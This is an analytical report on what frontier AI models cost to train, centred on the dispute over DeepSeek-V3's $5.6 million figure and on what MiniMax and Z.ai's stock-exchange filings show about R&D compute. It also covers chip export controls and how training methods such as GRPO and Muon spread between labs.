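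None of these checks proves that the figures are true. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but the token count and GPU hours are DeepSeek's own figures. If it had trained on twice as much text, the true compute would be twice the reported figure. Still, 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a large model of that time. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, and Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-72B.

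The reported hours also leave out the tests that preceded V3's training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives enough detail to estimate the compute for the tests of load balancing, 8-bit training and multi-token prediction at two larger model sizes. If each result came from a separate run, the 12 runs together used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. This estimate covers only the tests that DeepSeek published. The post-training hours also exclude the compute used to train an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that generated some of V3's training examples.

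### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, according to the model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. That is about 11 times as many as V3 took.

The difference arose because Meta did 11.6 times as much arithmetic. Its model used 10.9 times as many parameters per token and trained on about 5 percent more tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Divided by the GPU hours, this comes to 342 trillion operations per second for each chip, the same as for V3, so faster chips or better use of them can't explain the difference.

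DeepSeek's 8-bit training and communication methods therefore gave it no overall speed advantage over Meta, but they probably kept its mixture-of-experts model from training much more slowly. Meta later adopted the mixture-of-experts design for Llama 4. By the same rough calculation, the figures in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* imply an average of only about 240 trillion operations per second for the Scout and Maverick models.

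Llama 3.1 405B was not a weak model. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives it an ECI score of 128, five points below V3, and ranks it second among the 67 models that Epoch tracked at its release. DeepSeek tested the base models of V3, Llama and Qwen2.5-72B in the same way:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
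| Error in predicting text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| HellaSwag | 88.9 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |

V3 and Llama are almost equal at predicting text and choosing the most likely ending for a passage. V3 is well ahead in math and programming, perhaps partly because DeepSeek had increased their share of its training data. Comparing the base models is fairer than comparing the finished chat models, because V3's post-training used examples from R1. In a test on an earlier DeepSeek model, such examples raised the score on a set of math problems from 74.6 to 83.2 percent.

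Llama, however, used a lot of compute for its level of ability. Meta knew about mixture of experts but chose a standard dense design to keep training stable. The architecture differed little from Llama 2's, and Meta attributes the improvement mainly to better data and more compute. The model's size was close to optimal for a dense model trained with that much compute, so the main inefficiency was the dense design.

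Direct tests of mixture of experts suggest how much compute Meta could have saved by using it. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7× to 11×. The upper end comes from this same comparison with Llama, and they warn that the two models also differ in their chips and other methods. They prefer the lower end, which comes from an experiment in which both designs used the same amount of arithmetic per token. They also cite a small DeepSeek model that matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of 2.5×. If the true gain is between 2.5× and 7×, better data and the remaining methods must account for a further factor of 1.7 to 4.6.

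The release dates support the same conclusion. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1. If the 11.6-fold saving reflected progress across the whole field in that time, compute requirements would have been falling about 360-fold a year. At Epoch's best guess of tenfold a year, five months of progress would save a factor of only 2.6. Mixture of experts could explain the remaining factor of about 4.4. The saving is real, but much of it probably reflects Meta's choice of an older design, with a smaller part reflecting new progress by DeepSeek.

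The compute ratios are smaller for other dense models. By the 6 × N × D rule, Qwen2.5-72B took about 2.4 times as much compute as V3, and it did worse on most of the tests. Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million GPU hours, 2.5 times as many as V3, and Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B and its later versions score well below V3. Both ratios understate V3's advantage, because V3 is also the better model. Meta trained its smaller models on more text than would be best for a fixed training budget, to improve them without making them more expensive to run.

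GPT-4 is a more useful comparison for measuring catch-up progress, because it was a closed model that led the field. V3 surpassed it 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell almost threefold a year. The true rate was probably higher, since V3 scores seven ECI points more than GPT-4.

By late 2024, leading closed developers had probably improved their methods too. In early 2025, Epoch judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US companies in software efficiency. If that is right, V3 needed little compute because DeepSeek used good methods sooner than Meta did, and the closed leaders may have had better, unpublished ones.

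## Case study: the dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure

The $5.6 million figure comes from a short table near the beginning of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours of each training stage by $2, its assumed price for renting an H800 for an hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
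| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek adds that the total covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are test runs that change one part of a design to see what that part contributes. The company therefore never claimed to have developed V3 for $5.6 million.

DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so it presumably paid no hourly rent. The same run would cost $8.4 million at $3 per chip-hour and $4.2 million at $1.50. The assumed price matters less than the hours missing from the table.

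### How the press and investors read it

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, and for several weeks mostly specialists paid attention to its cost table. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a week later Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a claim circulating at the time that DeepSeek had trained its model for "$6M" and that the world therefore had far more AI chips than it needed. The analysis disputes this and reports that DeepSeek's models had already raised demand for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips enough to affect prices.

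Popular accounts treated the cost of the final training run as the cost of developing the model, and compared it with the billions that US companies spend on everything they do. Some journalists also attributed the V3 figure to R1. 404 Media wrote that R1 almost certainly cost much more than DeepSeek's paper claimed, although, as Patel and colleagues point out, the R1 paper didn't mention compute. Data Center Dynamics was more careful and noted that DeepSeek had not rented its servers and had done more than one run. But the simple version was still in circulation in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) described V3 and R1 as proof that a "relatively tiny budget" was enough for frontier-level performance.

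A fairer comparison for V3's $5.6 million is the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at the same $2 per GPU-hour. V3's saving was therefore large, but it was tens of millions of dollars, not billions.

DeepSeek's low prices have probably strengthened the impression that its models are cheap to develop. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that one version, V4-Flash, cost less than a hundredth as much to run on benchmark tests as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A later version sells for as little as $0.60 per million output tokens (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026). But however much a developer spent on research, it can charge little if its model is efficient to run or if it accepts a low margin. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win customers.

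### A ladder of costs

Patel and colleagues compare the $6 million headline to taking one item from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the whole product. Nathan Lambert, who was building open models at the research institute Ai2, had already objected in early January, before the market reacted, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Their estimates, and one from Amodei, run from the narrowest cost to the broadest:

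| What the cost covers | Estimate | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek | Plausible hours, assumed price |
| Experiments for V3 | $11–22 million | Lambert, as 2–4 times the final run | Informed guess |
| Staff | More than $10 million a year | Lambert | Rough lower bound |
| The whole company | About $500 million a year | Lambert | Very rough |
| Chips and servers | More than $500 million | Patel and colleagues | They are "confident" of it |
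| 50,000 chips | About $1 billion | Amodei | Uses a reported chip count |
| All servers | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | Uses the same chip count |
| Running those servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Uses the same chip count |

Adding these estimates together would count some costs twice, because hourly rent already includes a share of the owner's spending on hardware and electricity. If SemiAnalysis is right, buying and running the servers costs an average of about $51,000 per chip. Renting out a chip at $2 an hour would recover that in a little under three years of constant use. So $2 seems a reasonable price for the hours DeepSeek counted, though the $51,000 average mixes expensive chips with cheaper ones.

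### Experiments and staff

Lambert based his estimate for experiments on common practice, not on records from DeepSeek. Developers usually test ideas in thousands of small runs, with models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of text, to limit the time they spend on large runs that might fail. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it settled on the post-training recipe for one called Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only the last of them.

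Lambert's range is equivalent to between 160 and 310 training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Each run would take about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or a little over 1 percent of V3's pre-training compute. Thousands of smaller runs could use as much compute in total. The larger tests that DeepSeek published used nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, which would cost about $1 million at V3's rate. If Lambert is right, at least nine tenths of the compute DeepSeek used on experiments for V3 went to tests it never published.

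The research cost assigned to V3 depends partly on accounting choices. Patel and colleagues say that multi-head latent attention took a team several months and many GPU hours to develop, but DeepSeek had already used it in V2. Lambert's estimate also leaves out the early version of R1 that generated some of V3's training examples. V3's cost is overstated if it includes all of this shared work and understated if it includes none.

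Staff costs are easier to bound. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Patel and colleagues put the whole company at about 150 people. Lambert's figure of $10 million a year averages $72,000 per author, which seems low for a company that allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Paying all 150 employees $1.3 million each would cost about $200 million a year. The true figure is probably in the tens of millions, so even a few months of salaries may have cost more than V3's final run.

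### The chips DeepSeek owned

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions, and made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023. Patel and colleagues believe that by early 2025 DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the others were presumably H20s, a weaker model for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s.

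SemiAnalysis takes the count from its own model of the chip market, which outsiders can't readily check. Even if the count is right, V3's developers did not have all these chips to themselves. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, kept them in several places, and used them for trading and serving customers as well as research. H20s are also much better at running models than training them.

The other estimates don't provide independent support, because the billion-dollar figures depend largely on one unconfirmed count of 50,000 chips. Amodei took that count from press reports, warned that it might not be true, and multiplied it by roughly $20,000 a chip. He had called them "50,000 H100's" in interviews but later corrected himself. Lambert cites a range of 20,000 to 50,000 and credits the upper end to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, but describes the chips as equivalent to A100s, which are much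 slower than H100s.

DeepSeek's own description of its cluster gives a firmer lower bound. Renting 2,048 H800s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $36 million, more than six times the reported figure. V3's final run needed the cluster for about 57 days, and the chips seem very unlikely to have been idle for the rest of the year. Buying the chips at $30,000 each, Lambert's price for an H100, would cost $61 million. If DeepSeek really had 20,000 H800s and H100s, a year's use would be worth about $350 million at the same hourly rate, and V3's final run would account for less than 2 percent of that.

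### Restricted chips

Part of the dispute is about whether DeepSeek obtained its chips legally. The United States allowed exports of the H800 to China until October 2023 and still allowed the H20 in early 2025. It had never allowed the H100, so Amodei argued that any H100s DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. Nvidia said at the time that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

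In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Both statements could be true, since the officials described the chips DeepSeek had access to, and Nvidia described the chips it used. Tom's Hardware reports several investigations into whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

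None of this changes the cost of V3's final run much, because an H100 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H800 and the reported hours were more than enough for a model of V3's size. But a company with restricted chips would have a good reason not to list them, so the fact that DeepSeek hasn't disclosed its total hardware isn't evidence that the total was small.

Lambert notes that a Chinese company short of chips has a further incentive, because "we can do way more than you with less" is a much more motivating message than boasting about a large cluster.

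### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei's main objection is that V3 was cheap only in the way that any model released at the end of 2024 should have been. The argument goes like this:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic didn't need a larger or more expensive model to make it.
2. Anthropic trained it 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3.
3. The cost of a given capability falls about 4× a year, so by January 2025 an equally good model should have cost 3 to 4 times less.
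4. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth about a factor of 2 in training cost.
5. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about 8 times less than Sonnet, so V3 was on trend at best.

The factor of 8 is slightly too high for the dates Amodei gives. At 4× a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in 7 to 10 months. Doubling that for V3's lower quality gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. The actual saving depends on what "a few" means:

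| Assumed cost of Sonnet | V3's saving | Compared with the expected 4.5–6.3× |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6× | Behind the trend |
| $30 million | 5.4× | On trend |
| $50 million | 9.0× | Ahead of the trend |

V3 fits Amodei's trend if Sonnet cost between about $25 million and $35 million. That is a natural reading of "a few $10M's", but the phrase could also mean $50 million.

The factor of 2 for quality is also a judgment. Amodei says Sonnet was much better at real-world coding, while DeepSeek reports that V3 performed about as well as Sonnet and GPT-4o on standard tests. If the models were equally good and Sonnet cost $30 million, costs fell by 8× to 18× a year. That is well above Amodei's 4×, but the lower end is close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10×. V3 then looks like ordinary progress for the field, though Anthropic may not have calculated its costs the same way.

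Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay mainly to defend US export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play down V3. But he also wrote things that don't serve those interests. He called DeepSeek's engineering innovative, and he revealed that Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models, had cost only tens of millions of dollars. Willison had not seen these details about Sonnet anywhere else, and nobody outside Anthropic can check them.

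The essay is less convincing when it claims that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US AI labs. Amodei infers this from the reported 50,000 chips, which he guesses is a half to a third of what a major US company had. That comparison ignores how many of the chips were H20s. Lambert compares yearly budgets, roughly $500 million for DeepSeek and nearly $10 billion or more for large American technology companies. His comparison includes much bigger firms than Anthropic, but a twentyfold difference still seems large.

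### The cost of R1

DeepSeek published the cost of R1 eight months after releasing it. The supplement to its paper in *Nature* (September 2025) again assumes $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a precursor trained only with reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

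The breakdown is consistent with the other details in the supplement. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, or about 101,000 and 41,000 GPU hours.

Some headlines gave $294,000 as the whole cost of training R1. But DeepSeek started from V3's base model, so the final runs behind R1 cost about $5.9 million in total. The $294,000 figure leaves out 95 percent of that. DeepSeek also said it had first used A100s to prepare the experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The table doesn't include the hours on those A100s.

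The disclosure lets readers check guesses made in January. Amodei thought that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", since developers had only just begun to scale up this kind of training and could make huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $100,000. The reported figure falls between the two. Patel and colleagues expected R1 to have needed a lot of compute, and suspected that DeepSeek had left the number out because it would reveal more chips than DeepSeek had implied. The 512 chips in the supplement are only a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already disclosed. Failed and exploratory runs could still have used far more, so Patel and colleagues may be right about the project as a whole.

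### V4 and later disclosures

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major generation in April 2026. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the design in great detail but gives no GPU hours and no cost. It does give enough information to estimate the pre-training compute of the two models with the 6 × N × D rule:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Cost at V3's rate |
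|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $16 million |

The dollar figures for V4 assume that DeepSeek used H800s at the same speed as before, which may be wrong. Fortune and Tom's Hardware report that it trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The V4 report doesn't name the training chips, and mentions only that DeepSeek tested some of its communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Still, V4's final training run probably cost no more than a few tens of millions of dollars, even though the model is much larger than V3.

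The work around that run was evidently harder than for V3. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version while training V3. With V4, the loss repeatedly jumped, and rolling back helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek found two fixes that worked but says it doesn't fully understand why. Post-training had also grown. The company first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model.

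ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr about a relatively serious training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025. According to 36Kr, V4 was also late because DeepSeek had to move its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. Such problems add to the cost of developing a model, but a cost table like the one for V3 would leave them out.

High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder until June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside round of more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). In October, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting a further round of 100 billion yuan. Reuters couldn't immediately confirm the story (EconoTimes, *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise*, 2026).

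The June round alone would pay for about 1,300 final runs like V3's. The size of the round is only weak evidence of what V3 cost, because DeepSeek now has larger models to train and many more customers to serve. But it suggests the company expects to need more than a few million dollars per model to keep up. AsiaOne reports that DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing, which would probably require it to publish what it spends on research.

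### Which claims survive

The low reported cost of V3's final training run is credible, although outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens. The reported GPU-hours are plausible, $2 per GPU-hour is a reasonable price, and even Amodei took the figure at face value.

The claim that a few million dollars paid for the research behind V3 is false. DeepSeek excluded that research from its figure, and a year's use of the one cluster it has disclosed would alone cost $36 million. It is plausible but unproven that the whole company spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It would also be wrong to give V3's cost as $1.6 billion instead of $6 million, because the same servers supported other models, DeepSeek's customers and High-Flyer's trading.

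Lambert estimates that the final run used only 20 to 33 percent of the compute that went into V3, with the rest going to experiments, even though DeepSeek was a follower and could read a large published literature. The next follower may be able to spend less. Lambert thinks that anyone could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million within a few years, and that this would already have been true if DeepSeek had published its data and training code along with the weights.

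## Company accounts: whether followers escape the cost of research

DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders have to guess what it spends on research. Two other Chinese developers of open-weight models had to publish detailed accounts because they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They are MiniMax, which makes text, video and audio models, and Zhipu AI, which now goes by Z.ai.

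### What the filings show

A draft of MiniMax's listing document breaks down its research and development (R&D) spending:

| Period | Total R&D | Cloud computing for training | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.6 million | $4.1 million | 39% |
| 2023 | $70.0 million | $47.2 million | 68% |
| 2024 | $189.0 million | $140.6 million | 74% |
| January–September 2025 | $180.3 million | $142.4 million | 79% |

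Z.ai's spending followed the same pattern. Computing rose from 17 percent of its R&D costs in 2022 to 72 percent in the first half of 2025, according to NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*.

Total R&D spending has kept rising too. In 2025 it grew 34 percent at MiniMax, to $253 million (CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026)), and 45 percent at Z.ai, to 3.18 billion yuan, or about $440 million (CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026)). MiniMax spent $297 million on R&D in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026)).

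MiniMax cites revenue growing faster than R&D spending as evidence that its research has become more efficient. But that ratio would also improve if research cost as much as before and the company sold more. Rising R&D spending doesn't prove that copying saves nothing, since both companies now build much better models than they did in 2022. A better test is how they divide their compute between research and final training runs.

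### The split between research and final runs

The accounts don't give this split. MiniMax's training line includes final runs, experiments, evaluation and early prototypes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated it for Epoch AI. They took total R&D compute spending from the filings, then worked out what the final run of each released model should have cost:

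cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilization) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, and chip speed is in operations per hour. The researchers assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They compared each year of spending with the models released in the year beginning three months later, because companies pay for a model's development before releasing it. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

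| Company | R&D compute in 2024 | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The shares for the two Chinese companies cover slightly later periods than the dollar figures. The "other" compute includes compute for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic training data.

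If followers could skip most of the leader's research, they should spend a much larger share on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax's share is much larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to it. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, although that figure is too low because the total still includes video research.

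MiniMax spent about $180 million on training compute between October 2024 and September 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute budget was about 28 times as large. Because MiniMax put a larger share into final runs, OpenAI's budget for those runs was only about 12 times as large. If efficiency improves tenfold and both budgets grow fourfold each year, the lag formula implies that this larger share shortens MiniMax's lag from about 11 months to 8. The same effect shortens Z.ai's lag by less than a month.

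In absolute terms, however, the followers spent far less on research than OpenAI, which spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $200 million a year, or around 3 to 4 percent as much. Followers therefore avoid part of the cost of research, but they still spend several times more on it than on the final runs that produce their models.

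The estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI's split relies on media reports, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Z.ai's filings count only computing services from outside suppliers. Denain and Wu believe the company also owns and leases some hardware, which would make its true share for final runs lower than 12.3 percent, but NueFunnel reports that Z.ai owns no chips. MiniMax's total is more complete because the company has no training clusters of its own (ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*).

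### Why followers still pay for experiments

A follower can know that a method works without knowing how to make it work. Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor labs gives the example of reasoning models, which other companies had to work out for themselves after OpenAI showed they were possible. A follower may also have different chips and data, so it can't assume a leader's settings will suit its own model.

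Another possible reason is that MiniMax and Z.ai don't want to be followers. They release models often, sell them worldwide and try to beat their rivals at particular tasks. Their accounts show what they chose to spend, which may be well above the minimum needed to match an older closed model. A developer content to stay a year behind could run far fewer experiments, but no such company has published comparable accounts.

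Denain and Wu suggest that MiniMax's larger share for final runs might reflect training on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic has accused it of doing on a large scale. With only three companies to compare, they don't draw a firm conclusion.

### Run costs of later models

Developers and journalists have kept publishing very low training costs since DeepSeek-R1. In June 2025, MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning for its open-weight reasoning model M1 had taken three weeks on 512 H800 chips and would cost $534,700 at rental prices. That figure excludes base model training and all earlier experiments, and is less than 0.4 percent of what MiniMax spent on training compute in the first nine months of 2025.

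In November 2025, CNBC cited an unnamed source who put the training cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. Moonshot's team said in an online Q&A that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it went to research and experiments.

Z.ai has published enough about its 2026 model GLM-5.3-Flash to allow a rough estimate of its pre-training cost. The model, described in Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. At V3's cost per operation, it would have cost about $5 million. Z.ai spent $317 million on R&D in the first half of 2026, over 60 times as much.

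The estimate excludes post-training, which is becoming a larger part of the work. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's stronger model, has the same architecture and parameter count as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says the only difference is a month of additional post-training, which raised the share of coding tasks the model completed on an internal test by more than 50 percent. A calculation based on pre-training alone would leave out the cost of that improvement.

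### Where the savings went

Followers have used much of what they save to build larger and better models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and is the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which supposedly had 1.8 trillion. K3 is also about four times the size of DeepSeek-V3, which came out 19 months earlier, though its training compute may not have grown by the same factor.

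Z.ai made the same choice with its recent models. Over about 11 months, it released six versions of its main model, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3. Their score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 32 to 60, while the cost per task stayed around $0.20. Z.ai could have offered the old level of ability for much less, but in its main line it chose to offer more ability instead. It is now training a larger base model.

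One way cheaper capability can raise total spending is by increasing demand. Z.ai says its cost per token fell by 80 percent in 2026, while its customers' token use rose more than 40-fold. Forty times as many tokens at a fifth of the cost would make the total bill eight times as large. The company's cost of sales rose 7.4-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, mostly because of computing fees. The periods don't match exactly, but the growth in use clearly outweighed the savings.

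The other way is through training. Suppose a $10 million run produces a model that earns $15 million, and a $20 million run would produce one that earns $22 million. The smaller run is the better choice because its profit is $5 million rather than $2 million. If a new method halves the cost of both, the larger run becomes the better choice, with a profit of $12 million rather than $10 million. A company that can find other uses for better models will often choose an even larger run and spend more than it did before.

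Z.ai seems to see its market this way. It reports that every sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models, and in 2026 it roughly doubled its average price for programmers' access even as its costs per token fell. MiniMax likewise says that cheaper inference allows more post-training and experimentation. Both companies were addressing investors and had reasons to present their spending as productive, but their accounts confirm that the spending rose.

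### The widening difference in budgets

Leaders reinvest their savings too, and they have far more money to start with. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |

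If MiniMax and Z.ai kept spending at the same rates for the rest of the year, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute as the two combined, and about 7 times as much on R&D compute alone. Anthropic's figures are less certain than those for the other two companies because they come from press reports of its projections.

The difference appears to have grown since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). In the first half of 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $410 million a quarter on R&D and cost of sales, which include salaries as well as compute. At its fourfold growth rate, Anthropic would have spent about $6 billion a quarter in those months, or about 15 times as much.

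MiniMax's R&D spending grew 2.4-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, and Z.ai's grew 1.3-fold. If each company's training compute grows as fast as its R&D spending, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, MiniMax's lag behind Anthropic would lengthen by about two months a year and Z.ai's by about five. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

Z.ai and MiniMax are both trying to raise enough money to keep up. Z.ai plans to raise $2.2 billion through a second listing in Shanghai (Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026)), and MiniMax raised about $2 billion in July 2026 by selling shares and bonds. Together, these sums would cover less than six weeks of Anthropic's compute spending.

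### Limits on buying chips

Besides money, Chinese companies are constrained by US export controls, which restrict the chips they can use. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI named smuggling and cloud rental as ways for Chinese developers to get more compute. The United States has since made rental harder. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Before the rule, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

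The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The forecast comes from inside a company with an interest in how the rule is applied, but it suggests that a shortage of chips, more than of ideas, would limit Moonshot's pace. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before, releasing models every 12 months instead of every six would add three months to the average running lag, because users would wait longer for each replacement.

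Chinese chips may ease the shortage, at least for inference. Z.ai now serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 of them and says its cost per token for coding is now comparable to that on mainstream imported chips. The main technical difficulty was the Chinese chips' limited memory capacity and bandwidth. Serving customers on Chinese chips can free imported ones for training, but Z.ai's results don't show that Chinese chips can replace imported ones in training.

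## Records of how methods pass from leaders to followers

MiniMax and Z.ai can read everything other developers publish, yet they still use most of their research compute for experiments and other work outside final training runs. Technical reports help explain why, because developers of open-weight models usually name the methods they use and cite the papers they took them from. Readers can then see how long a method took to spread and how much work it took to adopt.

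### Five methods in other companies' models

| Method | First described | A later flagship from another company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 18 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Qwen3, April 2025 | 14 months |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Muon | nanoGPT speedrun, October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
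| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |

These delays are upper limits, because another company may have used a method earlier in a smaller model, and because developers settle a flagship's design months before they release it.

GRPO is a way to do reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

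A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. The older standard method trains a second model to predict the expected reward, but GRPO does not need that model. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematics, but the method became famous only with R1 in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out about three months after R1.

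Muon, an optimizer, also spread after someone had shown that it worked at scale. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports that in February 2025 Moonshot extended Muon to larger models by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and by adjusting the size of the updates. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes QK-Clip, a further fix for instabilities that Muon caused in a trillion-parameter model.

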